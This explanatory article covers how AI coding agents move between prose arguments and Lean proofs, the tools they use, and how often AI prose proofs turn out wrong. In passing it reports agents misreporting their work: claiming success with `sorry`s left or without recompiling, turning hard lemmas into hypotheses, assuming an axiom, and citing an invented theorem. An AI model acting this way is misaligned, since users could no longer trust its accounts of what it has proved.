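# How AI coding agents combine prose reasoning with Lean proofs, and how far to trust the result

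## What a prose proof and a Lean proof each establish

A mathematical proof is an argument that a statement must be true, given other statements that readers already accept. Mathematicians usually write proofs in prose, meaning ordinary sentences mixed with formulas, and other mathematicians read them and judge whether they are correct. They can also write a proof as code, in a language designed so that a program can check every step. The most popular such language among mathematicians is Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft.

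Writing a proof in code used to take a great deal of labour. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. AI has reduced this labour through autoformalization, in which a language model reads a paper and translates its mathematics into Lean statements and proofs. Hales dates the arrival of autoformalization as a practical tool to 2026. In September of that year, Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code now produce both prose arguments and Lean proofs, often for the same theorem.

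A prose proof and a Lean proof give a reader different things, even when they prove something nobody doubts, like the fact that the sum of two even numbers is even.

### The proof in prose

> Let a and b be even. Then a = 2s and b = 2t for some whole numbers s and t. So a + b = 2s + 2t = 2(s + t), which is even.

Most readers will rightly accept this proof at a glance, but it leaves out some details. *Prove that the sum of two even integers is even*, an annotated version of the same argument, adds that s + t must be a whole number, which it is because adding whole numbers gives a whole number. It also points out that the proof needs two different letters, since a and b may be the doubles of different numbers.

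Suppose someone proving that the sum of two even numbers is even carelessly uses the same letter for both, writing a = 2s and b = 2s. Then a + b = 4s, which is even. The conclusion is true and the algebra is correct, but the argument is wrong because it covers only the case where a equals b. If it held in general, every sum of two even numbers would be a multiple of 4, and 2 + 4 is not. A reader will probably catch this mistake in a three-sentence proof but might miss it on page 60 of a long paper.

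A prose proof works by persuading a reader, and its writer leaves out steps the reader can be expected to fill in. This is mostly helpful because it keeps the main idea visible, but it means that trust in the proof depends on who has read it and how carefully. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics: no researcher can verify every result, so most people take most results on the word of others.

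### The same proof in Lean

In Lean one begins with the claim. This version, lightly adapted, comes from an introduction by ZIB (2024), a mathematics institute in Berlin. Lean ignores whatever follows two dashes on a line, which leaves room for notes to the reader:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem sum_of_even_is_even
    (a b : ℤ)           -- two integers
    (ha : Even a)       -- first assumption
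    (hb : Even b) :     -- second assumption
    Even (a + b) := by  -- conclusion
  sorry                 -- no proof yet
```

The Lean statement is the theorem's text up to `:=`, which expresses the claim but not its proof. `(a b : ℤ)` introduces two integers. The labels `ha` and `hb` name the assumptions that a and b are even, so that the proof can refer to them. The conclusion, `Even (a + b)`, follows the statement's last colon.

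The first line loads Mathlib, the human-reviewed library of mathematics in Lean on which most proofs build. Hales puts its size at nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, from more than 700 contributors. `Even` is defined there. Mathlib's *Squares and even elements* defines a as even if a = r + r for some r, while the prose proof wrote an even number as 2s. The two definitions are equivalent for integers, but a reader has to look up Mathlib's definition to know that.

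The word `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The file compiles, with a warning that the theorem uses `sorry`. If the user puts the cursor just before that word, the editor displays this:

```
1 goal
a b : ℤ
ha : Even a
hb : Even b
⊢ Even (a + b)
```

This is a goal, or proof obligation: what remains to prove at this point, after the sign ⊢, together with the facts available for proving it. To get rid of a goal one writes tactics. A tactic is a command that solves a goal or turns it into simpler ones. Five of them will do here, in place of the `sorry`:

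```lean
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨t, ht⟩ := hb
  use s + t
  rw [hs, ht]
  ring
```

After each one the display changes.

| Tactic | New facts on display | What remains to prove |
|---|---|---|
| `obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := ha` | `s : ℤ` and `hs : a = s + s` (in place of `ha`) | `⊢ Even (a + b)` |
| `obtain ⟨t, ht⟩ := hb` | `t : ℤ` and `ht : b = t + t` (in place of `hb`) | `⊢ Even (a + b)` |
| `use s + t` | none | `⊢ a + b = s + t + (s + t)` |
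| `rw [hs, ht]` | none | `⊢ s + s + (t + t) = s + t + (s + t)` |
| `ring` | none | No goals |

This Lean proof follows the prose proof nearly sentence for sentence. The two `obtain` lines unpack what it means for a and b to be even. `use s + t` supplies the number whose double should equal a + b, which turns the goal from a claim about evenness into an equation. The tactic `rw`, short for "rewrite", substitutes for a and b, and `ring` does the algebra. No separate step is needed to show that s + t is a whole number, because Lean tracks the kind of every object and the sum of two integers is an integer.

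Now make the careless writer's mistake in Lean, and use the letter s both times. Lean does not merge the two numbers. It keeps both and marks the older one with a dagger, so that the facts read `a = s✝ + s✝` and `b = s + s`. If the author carries on with `use s + s`, the equation left over after the rewriting is

```
⊢ s✝ + s✝ + (s + s) = s + s + (s + s)
```

which holds only if the two numbers happen to be equal. The tactic `ring` cannot close it, and the theorem fails to compile. The flaw that a tired reader might pass over in prose has become an equation on the screen, with the gap in plain sight.

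There is a shorter way to prove the theorem. Mathlib's *Parity of integers* already contains a stronger fact, that a sum of two integers is even exactly when both are even or both are odd. ZIB shows that a search command, `exact?`, finds it and suggests a proof in one line:

```lean
  exact Int.even_add.mpr { mp := fun a ↦ hb, mpr := fun a ↦ ha }
```

This line proves the theorem just as well as the five tactics above, but hardly anyone would learn from it why the theorem is true.

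### What Lean's acceptance covers

Lean's tactics build a complete proof object, which Lean passes to the kernel, the small program that checks every finished proof. Trust in the proof therefore rests on the kernel rather than on the tactics. Lean represents a statement as a type, like "integer" in a programming language, and a proof as an object of that type. Checking a proof is then much the same as checking that a function meant to return an integer does so. The author may write the single word `ring`, but the object that reaches the kernel has to account for all of the algebra. The Lean textbook *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* says that every step must be justified by earlier definitions and theorems, all the way down to basic axioms and rules.

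Readers therefore don't need to trust the tactics or whoever chose them. According to the Lean reference manual, the worst that a faulty tactic can cause is a confusing error message, since the kernel would reject a wrong proof. The kernel can also have bugs, and *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the additional kernels that now come with Lean for this reason.

Every chain of justification has to stop somewhere. The axioms of a proof are the unproved assumptions on which it finally rests, and Lean keeps track of them. Anyone can list them with the command `#print axioms` followed by the theorem's name. In a normal proof the list contains nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms:

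- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type that has at least one.
- `Quot.sound` lets a proof treat related objects as equal after grouping them together, as one does in treating 1/2 and 2/4 as the same fraction.

These are harmless by the standards of ordinary mathematics. Hales cites 1997 work by Benjamin Werner showing that one can translate standard set theory into a logic like Lean's. A version of that logic translates back into set theory with the added assumption that certain very large sets exist.

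The same list of axioms also shows whether a proof is unfinished. Lean implements `sorry` as an axiom, `sorryAx`, which the Lean reference manual notes can prove anything. If a theorem looks complete but depends on another theorem whose proof is still a `sorry`, `sorryAx` appears in the first theorem's list.

When the kernel accepts a proof and the list is clean, the Lean statement follows from the axioms. For almost any practical purpose, that settles whether the statement is true, but not whether it is the statement anyone wanted. If the file had asked for `Even (a + a)`, Lean would have accepted a proof of that too, and no error would have flagged the missing `b`. A Lean statement is faithful if it says what the mathematician meant, which Lean cannot check. *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, gives this as the main reason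 for mathematicians to learn to read Lean. Everyday speech makes the point easy to miss. In his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard observes that people use the word "theorem" for both a statement and its proof, while Lean keeps the two strictly separate.

*Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* (Naskręcki, 2026) holds that a chatbot's prose "proof" carries no guarantee. This is literally correct, but the argument can still be evidence, since a competent reader who works through it and finds no gap has some reason to believe its conclusion. Prose also makes the claim itself easier to understand, because a mathematician can read "the sum of two even numbers is even" and know at once what it means, without looking up anybody's definition of `Even`.

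### Why a compiler suits a coding agent

A simple chatbot writes one answer to a question. If the answer contains Lean code with a misspelled theorem name, the mistake stays there until somebody tries to compile the code. A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs programs and acts on their output over many steps. It can save the code to a file, run Lean, read the error, correct the name and run Lean again without supervision.

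Good error messages matter a great deal for this way of working, and Lean's are unusually good. When a proof fails, Lean reports the location in the file and, if something remains unproved, the remaining goals in full. For example, if the word `ring` is deleted from the proof above, the error message contains the exact equation that still needs an argument. The agent can also make many attempts, because a wrong one only uses some computing time and can't pass merely by being well written. A human or AI checking prose is less reliable. Their comments may be mistaken, or so vague that the agent has to guess what is wrong, and they may approve a flawed argument because it reads well.

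Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, attribute the fit between AI agents and Lean to Lean's design, in which a small trusted kernel checks the proofs, so nobody has to trust the proofs themselves. The kernel checks a proof the same way whether an agent found it by insight or by trying four hundred variations, and the code can be as ugly as the one-line proof above, or uglier. Liehr and colleagues likewise say they care little about code quality in one-off verifications of research papers, as long as the code compiles the intended theorem.

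This feedback concerns only the proof. The compiler can show an agent that an equation is still open, but not that the theorem at the top of the file is the wrong one. Anyone who runs a coding agent on mathematics, or judges its output, therefore needs to check whether the argument is correct and whether it proves the right claim. With a prose proof, a reader has to check both. With a Lean proof, the kernel does nearly all the checking of the argument, but a person still has to read the statement and the definitions it uses to check that the claim is the right one. This takes some training. Taylor (2026), a mathematician with little programming experience, reports in *Lean for the working mathematician* that about 10 hours of classes were enough to check with confidence that AI had formalized Taylor's own papers correctly.

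## How a coding agent moves between prose and Lean

A coding agent asked to prove a theorem usually begins in prose, even if the user only wants a Lean proof. In prose the agent can skip routine steps and abandon a bad idea after two sentences. It then checks the argument in Lean, where it often fails at first. On a hard theorem the agent goes back and forth between prose and Lean many times.

### The working cycle

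The agent starts by reading the task, including the files around the theorem, since an existing project may already define the objects involved. Then it sketches a proof. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google agent that writes a prose argument for every goal before it attempts the Lean proof. If it cannot turn that argument into working Lean, it drafts a longer prose plan that derives the goal from a few lemmas, which are smaller statements, each with its own proof, that serve as steps towards a theorem.

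The agent moves to Lean when the steps of its plan are precise enough to state there. It writes each step as a Lean statement with `sorry` in place of the proof, and then proves the theorem from those statements. If the file compiles, the theorem follows as long as every step is true. Checking this early can save the agent hours of proving a lemma that turns out not to help. The statements and their dependencies carry over from the prose, but the reasons for believing them carry over only as comments.

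Ilin (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium*, documents a 10-day run of this kind, on a theorem about charged plasma, in which Claude Code made 17,334 tool calls. Google's Gemini DeepThink wrote the prose proof, and within hours Claude Code had turned it into a Lean file of more than 1,000 lines, with about 25 `sorry`s marking the gaps. The count fell to zero for an abstract version of the theorem, rose by 35 when Claude Code began on the physical case, and reached zero again a day later. In such projects the count often rises because the agent has started a new part of the plan, so it is a poor measure of daily progress.

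To fill in a `sorry`, the agent needs to see what Lean shows a human user. Lean has a language server, a program that supplies the editor with goals and error messages. Oliver Dressler's lean-lsp-mcp gives coding agents the same information. Dressler explained the reason for it in a forum discussion, Asher's *MCP Tools for LLMs and Agentic Mathematics* (2025): agents working in an editor could read the files but not the display of goals. *FLARE* (2026) lists these among its tools:

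| Tool | What the agent gets |
|---|---|
| `lean_diagnostic_messages` | All errors and warnings in a file |
| `lean_goal` | The goal at a chosen point in a proof |
| `lean_multi_attempt` | The goals that remain after each of several tactics, all tried at the same point |
| `lean_hover_info` | The definition behind a name |
| `lean_verify` | A check that a proof is sound |

The agent can use the kind of error to choose a repair. According to *OProver* (2026), an unsolved goal usually means the proof needs an intermediate lemma or a split into cases. If an automatic tactic fails, the agent can replace it with explicit steps. A type mismatch, such as a whole number used in place of a real number, may only need a conversion.

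Many of these errors have little to do with the mathematical idea. *MathAdv* (2026) compares failed and successful Lean proofs and finds that many failures start sensibly, then break on a missing step, an unsuitable tactic or a nonexistent lemma. In one case the model used a tactic for linear arithmetic on a claim about divisibility. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) likewise traces the largest share of its agent's errors to misidentified or misused Mathlib theorems and tactics. An agent should therefore look up a lemma rather than rely on memory. skills.sh's *Lean 4 Theorem Proving*, a set of instructions for coding agents, makes "Search before prove" a rule.

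An agent can also keep repairing a proof for a long time without making progress. A stuck Lean proof looks much the same whether the agent has picked a poor tactic or the goal is false, so the agent needs a rule for when to stop. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) limits the number of repairs for each lemma. When the agent reaches the limit, a check can trigger a split, and a planning agent then replaces the lemma with smaller ones. Another check looks for lemmas that cannot be true, ideally before the agent has used up its repairs on them. In *OpenProver* (2026), the agent corrects its prose proof if it finds a flaw there while repairing the Lean proof.

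When a Lean proof fails, the agent returns to prose with the goal that would not close and the facts available for proving it. This is far more useful than knowing only that the proof failed, because the agent can try to prove that one goal in prose. If it finds a convincing argument, the problem is probably in the Lean code, and the agent can keep repairing it. If it finds none, it should start to suspect that the goal itself is wrong.

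Going back too soon also wastes work. In Asher's discussion, the Lean user Alexander Heckett described the Claude Code of May 2025 as "quite skittish". If an approach didn't work at once, it would switch to a completely different one. Agents also tend to stop too soon. The cycle should end only when the file compiles without `sorry` and uses no axioms beyond the standard ones. Freer (2025), in *Lean Skill for Claude Code*, shared instructions that curb Claude's tendency to claim success without recompiling, or with `sorry`s still in the file.

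### A false claim in arithmetic modulo 6

Arithmetic modulo 6 uses only the numbers 0 to 5 and replaces each sum or product with its remainder on division by 6. For example, 2 · 5 = 4, because 10 leaves remainder 4. Suppose a user asks an agent to prove that, in this arithmetic, 2x = 2y implies x = y.

The obvious prose argument is "cancel the 2", which works for ordinary whole numbers. The agent writes the Lean statement, using Mathlib's name `ZMod 6` for the numbers modulo 6:

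```lean
import Mathlib

theorem cancel_two (x y : ZMod 6)
    (h : 2 * x = 2 * y) : x = y := by
  sorry
```

This compiles, with the usual warning. The agent then searches Mathlib for a cancellation lemma and finds `mul_left_cancel₀`, by which a · b = a · c implies b = c whenever a is not 0. That looks like exactly the right lemma, since 2 is not 0 modulo 6. The agent replaces the `sorry` with

```lean
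  exact mul_left_cancel₀ (by decide) h
```

where `by decide` is there to prove by calculation that 2 ≠ 0. Lean rejects the line because it cannot find `IsLeftCancelMulZero (ZMod 6)`. In plain words, the lemma applies only in number systems where one may cancel any nonzero factor, and Lean has no proof that arithmetic modulo 6 is such a system.

This error doesn't show that the claim is false. Mathlib might simply lack the fact. An agent that treats the error as a Lean problem will go on to try other lemmas and tactics, and could do so for as long as its budget lasts. But here there are only 36 pairs of x and y, and a coding agent can run a short Python program to test them all:

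```python
for x in range(6):
    for y in range(6):
        if (2*x) % 6 == (2*y) % 6 and x != y:
            print(x, y)
```

The first pair it prints is x = 0, y = 3. Indeed 2 · 0 = 0, and 2 · 3 = 6, which is also 0 modulo 6. Five more pairs break the claim too. The agent can give the counterexample to Lean, so that nobody has to trust the Python:

```lean
example : ¬ ∀ x y : ZMod 6, 2 * x = 2 * y → x = y := by
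  intro h
  have bad : (0 : ZMod 6) = 3 := h 0 3 (by decide)
  exact absurd bad (by decide)
```

The first line states that the claim does not hold for all x and y. The proof assumes it does, applies it to 0 and 3, and derives 0 = 3, which is false modulo 6.

Now the agent returns to prose with a better question, namely why cancellation fails here. To cancel a factor a is to multiply both sides by an inverse of a, a number b with b · a = 1. Modulo 6 the multiples of 2 are 0, 2 and 4, never 1, so 2 has no inverse. Only 1 and 5 do. The missing hypothesis is that the factor must be invertible, and with it the argument goes through:

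> Let ba = 1 and ax = ay. Multiplying both sides of the second equation by b gives b(ax) = b(ay). So (ba)x = (ba)y, which means x = y.

The Lean version follows the same steps. Here `calc` introduces a chain of equations:

```lean
theorem cancel_invertible (a b x y : ZMod 6)
    (hb : b * a = 1)         -- a has an inverse, b
    (h : a * x = a * y) : x = y := by
  calc
    x = b * (a * x) := by rw [← mul_assoc, hb, one_mul]
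    _ = b * (a * y) := by rw [h]
    _ = y           := by rw [← mul_assoc, hb, one_mul]
```

The new theorem is true, but it isn't what the user asked for, because it no longer covers the factor 2. The agent has to report this. If the user's larger argument needs the 2, it may be better to prove that 2x = 2y modulo 6 implies that x and y are equal or differ by 3. The worst correction would be to keep the 2 and add the hypothesis that 2 is invertible. Lean would accept a proof of that too, but the theorem would never apply because the hypothesis is false modulo 6.

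The same thing happens in real projects. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports on coding agents that translated the correctness proof of a C compiler into Lean. One translated statement had lost an assumption. The agents built a counterexample that Lean's kernel accepted, which justified repairing the statement, and then went back to proving. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran a simple agent on a public collection of conjectures in Lean. The agent produced short disproofs of several, including the Poincaré conjecture, whose Lean version was missing a hypothesis.

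However, an added hypothesis sometimes replaces a missing proof instead of correcting the claim. In Ilin's plasma project, Claude Code kept turning lemmas that it found hard to prove into assumptions of the main theorem. After four days the theorem had 42 hypotheses, most of which the agent should have proved; the final version has 12. The file compiled throughout. Ilin adopted the rule that a `sorry` is better than an unnecessary hypothesis, because a `sorry` leaves the gap visible. As a further test, suggested by the modulo-6 example, an agent that wants to add a hypothesis should, where it can, show a case in which the claim fails without it.

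### Numina-Lean-Agent

*Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around Claude Code that keeps prose and Lean work largely apart. Claude Code runs the whole process and decides which tools to call. It calls them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to outside programs.

The system uses Dressler's lean-lsp-mcp to work with Lean. Besides the tools in the table above, lean-lsp-mcp offers `lean_run_code`, which compiles a separate snippet, and two search tools. One searches the local project and Lean's standard library, and the other, Loogle, searches Mathlib. Loogle accepts only strictly formatted queries, so Liu and colleagues added their own tool, LeanDex, which takes a description in ordinary language and searches for matching theorems in Mathlib and other Lean packages.

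The prose prover is a separate program that runs on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. One copy of the model, the generator, writes a proof. Another, the verifier, reads it three times independently and accepts it only if it judges the proof correct each time. Otherwise, the generator revises the proof using the verifier's comments, for up to 20 rounds. An accepted proof may still be wrong, but it gives Claude Code a detailed argument to translate into Lean. The last tool, Discussion Partner, lets Claude Code ask another language model for ideas when it gets stuck on a proof or cannot choose between strategies.

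Liu and colleagues tested the system on the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, an annual mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. Kung and colleagues note that the median human score that year was 2 points out of 120. The agent received the problems as Lean statements and had no internet search. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the main model, it proved all 12. The closed-source AxiomProver had also proved all 12, and Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, had solved 10.

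The same system solved 4 problems without the prose prover and 11 with it. A large part of the explanation is probably that Opus 4.5 could write the Lean but not find the arguments. But the prose prover also added a second model and a good deal of extra computation, and the comparison does not separate these effects. A prose proof is also of little use to a model that cannot test its translation. Kung and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro correct prose proofs of olympiad-style problems and asked for Lean proofs without any compiler feedback. In 128 attempts per problem, it solved no more of them than it had without the prose.

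Liu and colleagues also tested whether revision helped, but only on one problem, B4. With revision, the system finished the Lean proof after 5 rounds. When the prose prover instead wrote a fresh solution each round, the system had not finished the proof after 10 rounds.

In the twelfth problem, A5, the agent repeatedly got stuck on one lemma about counting permutations. Liu and colleagues suspected that its context had grown too long for it to stay focused. In the successful run, a subagent (a separate session with its own task) took over the lemma and turned a prose hint from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 into Lean. The full proof took 34 hours and came to 3,263 lines, while two of the easier problems took half an hour each.

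Liu and colleagues put the cost at roughly $50 for most problems, $300 for B6 and $1,000 for A5, or about $1,800 in all. The paper calls these figures budgets, but the team calculated them after the proofs were finished. Liu said so in a forum thread, *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025* (Liu, 2026), when the mathematician Joseph Myers asked how much humans had steered the system from problem to problem. Liu also said that the agent had split off the difficult lemma in A5 on its own.

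In the same thread, Eric Wieser, an experienced Lean user, tried the public demo on a small problem, and the agent gave up and assumed an axiom. Wieser thought it highly likely that the theorem was misstated. Myers confirmed that it was, because in Mathlib a general measure of length, area and volume differs from ordinary volume by a constant factor. The agent might have found the error if it had returned to prose instead of assuming the axiom.

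The system did notice such a problem while working on a research paper. Two human experts and the agent formalized recent results on the Brascamp–Lieb inequalities, a family of inequalities in analysis, in under two weeks, writing more than 8,000 lines of Lean. The agent found that one lemma failed in dimension zero as stated, so it added a hypothesis and explained why in a comment. Liu and colleagues count this as a strength of general agents, and here it is one, because the comment lets a reader see and judge the change. The agent had more trouble with a step that the prose did not mention, converting real numbers to non-negative real numbers, which Lean treats as different types. It failed completely on this step until the team changed the workflow to deal with such conversions in advance.

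### From specialised provers to general agents

Until 2025, most systems for proving theorems in Lean relied on models trained for that purpose, because general language models wrote Lean badly. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, searched for a proof tactic by tactic. Later models such as DeepSeek-Prover-V2 wrote whole proofs at once. Requena and colleagues point out that Lean and Mathlib change quickly, so a specialised system built for one version may soon stop being useful.

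General agents were clumsy at first. In May 2025 Heckett connected Claude Code to two Lean tools and, after much guidance, got a 50-line proof that x² + x⁴ is convex. This cost $16, most of which went on setting up the tools. Heckett then added DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to handle the details while Claude Code managed the overall proof. Within a year the general models had improved so much that this division of labour was often unnecessary.

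Models prove more in Lean when they can run it and try again. Kung and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 128 separate attempts at each Putnam 2025 problem, without feedback, and it solved none. Goedel-Prover-V2, a model trained for Lean, also solved none. The same Gemini model solved all 12 inside LEAP, which sends Lean's errors back to it and splits hard goals into lemmas. Requena and colleagues added features to a simple agent one at a time and found that revision after compiler feedback helped most, followed by a memory of earlier attempts and then library search.

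Some of Numina-Lean-Agent's parts have since become unnecessary too. Moalla and colleagues' simple agent, h1, has no separate prose prover and no fixed plan for dividing up a proof. With GPT-5.2 as its only model, it solved all 12 Putnam problems for $565, including $81.52 for A5. A separate prose prover is less necessary when the main model can find the argument by itself, but it did help Numina. Using Opus 4.5, Numina solved 11 problems with the prose prover and 4 without it, while h1 solved 7 using the same model.

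The choice of Lean tools also matters less than one might expect. Moalla and colleagues removed h1's search tools, its language server and its means of testing fragments of a proof, leaving only the compiler's response to each edit. h1 then solved 49 of 100 Putnam problems, down from 69, and 49 of the 100 advanced algebra problems in FATE-X, down from 63. Restoring any one search tool, or the means of testing fragments, recovered most of the loss. Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *AutoformBench* that the agent could do without dedicated Mathlib search, but almost no proofs succeeded when it could not run Lean at all.

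Coding agents can already run Lean from the command line. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on 100 software-verification tasks without any special Lean tools. They solved between 93 and 100 of the tasks, depending on the model and settings. With Claude Fable 5, plain Claude Code solved 96 for $157, while Numina-Lean-Agent solved 86 for $2,011. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Claude Code could make up to eight separate attempts at each task and Numina had one long attempt, but the results give little reason to pay for the extra machinery on tasks like these.

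Plain Claude Code still has weaknesses on harder problems. In Moalla and colleagues' tests, it solved 63 of the FATE-X problems with Opus 4.8. It solved 73 when given their instructions and Lean tools, and h1 solved 83 with the same model. Claude Code could stop before submitting its proof to the final check or after the check rejected it, whereas h1 has the model continue with the error and a summary of its findings so far.

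Extra tools still help when the agent has to write the Lean statement as well as the proof. Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *AIPROVER*, tested agents on prose theorems and proofs that had no public Lean version. Claude Code alone produced a correct formalization in 41.9% of cases. The figure rose to 72.5% with Numina-Lean-Agent added and was 79.8% with AIPROVER, their own system. So a user with a settled Lean statement can reasonably start with a plain coding agent and a firm instruction to keep going until the final check passes, but the additional tools are still useful for translating a research paper.

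## How often the prose argument is wrong

A coding agent that reasons in prose first can spend hours trying to formalize an incorrect argument. How often the prose argument is wrong depends mostly on how hard the problem is. Published error rates also differ because people count different things.

### What an error rate counts

A single wrong step makes a whole proof wrong. Suppose an agent writes 100 proofs of 20 steps each, and ten of the proofs contain one wrong step each. Then 0.5% of the steps are wrong, but 10% of the proofs are. A paper that depends on all 100 proofs is wrong as it stands.

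The success rate also depends on whether declined problems are counted. First Proof (2026), a project run by mathematicians, tested five AI systems in October on ten research problems whose solutions were not yet public. Anthropic's entry, Siege, solved three and declined to answer five, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Siege therefore solved 30% of the problems, but 60% of the proofs it submitted (three of five) were correct. The 30% is relevant to someone who wants a problem solved, and the 60% to someone deciding whether to trust a proof Siege has already submitted.

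Pooling several systems makes the results look better. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of First Proof's second round, which tested four systems on ten problems in June 2026. Seven of the problems were solved by at least one system, but only 17 of the 39 submitted proofs passed. Six of the best system's nine proofs passed, and one of the worst system's ten.

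People can also pick out the good attempts before anyone counts how many were right. For some problems in the first round, OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* presented the best of a few attempts, chosen by human judgment. This is a fair way to show what a model can do, but users can't learn from it how often a single answer will be right. Announcements of newly solved problems are worse in this respect, since they usually leave out the problems the AI failed to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote the mathematician Terence Tao: "Successes are announced and failures are not."

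### Error rates on research problems

The largest audit with human graders comes from Google DeepMind. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a database of problems posed by Paul Erdős, and Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran Google's Gemini on 700 that the database listed as open. An AI checker read the answers and kept 212. Human experts were able to grade 200 of these:

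| Verdict | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

Here, 68.5% of the proofs were mathematically wrong, and 93.5% were either wrong or did not answer the question. Most of the 13 successes were not new, since Feng and colleagues found earlier solutions in the literature for eight of the problems they count as addressed. They suggest that the problems had stayed "open" because few people had looked at them.

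These numbers are from January 2026, and models have improved a great deal since. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that in First Proof's first round, in February, experts accepted about five of OpenAI's ten solutions, and a majority of assessors accepted six from Google DeepMind's Aletheia. That round had no formal grading. The October round, described in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), is a much better test. Each system had 24 hours, one attempt at each problem and no human help, and about 30 expert referees graded the answers without knowing which system had written them.

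| System | Main model | Problems solved, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with help from other models | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra on its own | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 (declined 5) |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 |

ProofCouncil, the best system, got one problem in ten wrong and cost $1,888. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest single model, got three in ten wrong and cost $36. A more complex system doesn't always do better. MerLean used GPT-6 Astra but solved fewer problems than Astra did alone.

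The figures are only rough estimates. If the ten problems were a random sample, a score of 7 would be compatible with a true success rate from about 35% to 93%. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that the third round counted a problem as solved despite small errors that were easy to fix, and gave zero for a blank answer or an admitted partial result. A wrong answer could score below zero, which gave the systems a reason to withhold an answer when unsure. The second round had no such penalty, so the two rounds' results shouldn't be pooled.

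The problems are also harder than most of what an agent has to prove. Before the second round, the organisers tried candidate problems on several leading models, which solved none of the ten later used in the test. An agent writing out the proof of a routine lemma should do far better.

Competition problems are easier than research problems, and their proofs are shorter. At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), official graders gave a system built on the Nemotron model 30 points out of 42, just enough for a gold medal. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports full marks on four of the six problems, for 28 points. The other two proofs together therefore earned two of a possible 14 points, although both had passed the system's own checking panel.

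### The kinds of error

The referee reports from First Proof's second round are the best public record of how prose arguments go wrong. They cover systems from June 2026, and current models probably make these errors less often, but the errors are still worth knowing because most of them look plausible.

Abouzaid and colleagues noticed that, across problems, the AI solutions explained routine parts in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest steps, sometimes with only an appeal to "standard arguments". One solution, by ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, covered easy material at length and then dealt with the crucial step in a vague paragraph that cited important works unrelated to the claim. Human authors also skip steps, but usually the ones they find easy. With an AI proof, it is a good idea to start reading where the explanation suddenly becomes less detailed.

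**A dropped hypothesis.** One problem was about Möbius bands, the loops made by giving a strip of paper a half twist and joining the ends. Richard Schwartz, who set the problem, had already proved how long the strip must be relative to its width if the paper can bend but not stretch. The problem asked for the same bound for maps that lengthen some parts of the strip and shorten others. Momus, a system from Princeton, applied Schwartz's theorem directly, even though the theorem assumes that no lengths change. This mistake is hard to make in Lean, because using a theorem there requires a proof of each of its hypotheses.

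On a problem about random processes, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a real theorem but misstated it, saying that it held everywhere when it holds only *almost* everywhere. "Almost everywhere" allows exceptions, as long as their total size is negligible. Those exceptions were what made the problem difficult, and the argument skipped them by relying on the misstated theorem. The referees thought that a non-expert would have trouble finding this error.

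The same model also invented a theorem. It claimed that Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem, was essentially the statement to be proved, and then deduced the answer in a few lines. The paper contains no such result. This error is much easier to catch than the missing "almost", since anyone can check the paper.

Sometimes a later step in a proof relies on a stronger claim than the earlier lemma established. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a solution to an olympiad problem. An early lemma showed that a certain set S cannot contain both a number d and its negative −d. A later step used the lemma as though it showed that all nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. The set containing 1 and −2 satisfies the first claim but not the second.

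On a problem about lattices, Momus divided the proof into cases, solved an easy one, and then used an unjustified claim to declare the whole theorem proved. The referees had found no mathematical errors before that claim, so the individual steps up to that point would have passed a check. The reader also has to check that the proof covers every case. Lean checks this automatically, because each case remains a goal until the proof deals with it.

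Some errors are **slips in calculation**, such as a lost minus sign or a wrong exponent. Momus began its answer to Guth's problem with two false inequalities between quantities that depend on the side lengths of two boxes. Multiplying all the side lengths by c multiplies the left side of each inequality by c⁴ and the right side by c⁵, so neither inequality can hold at every scale. A referee could see this without reading the rest of the argument, and an agent can run the same test by substituting numbers.

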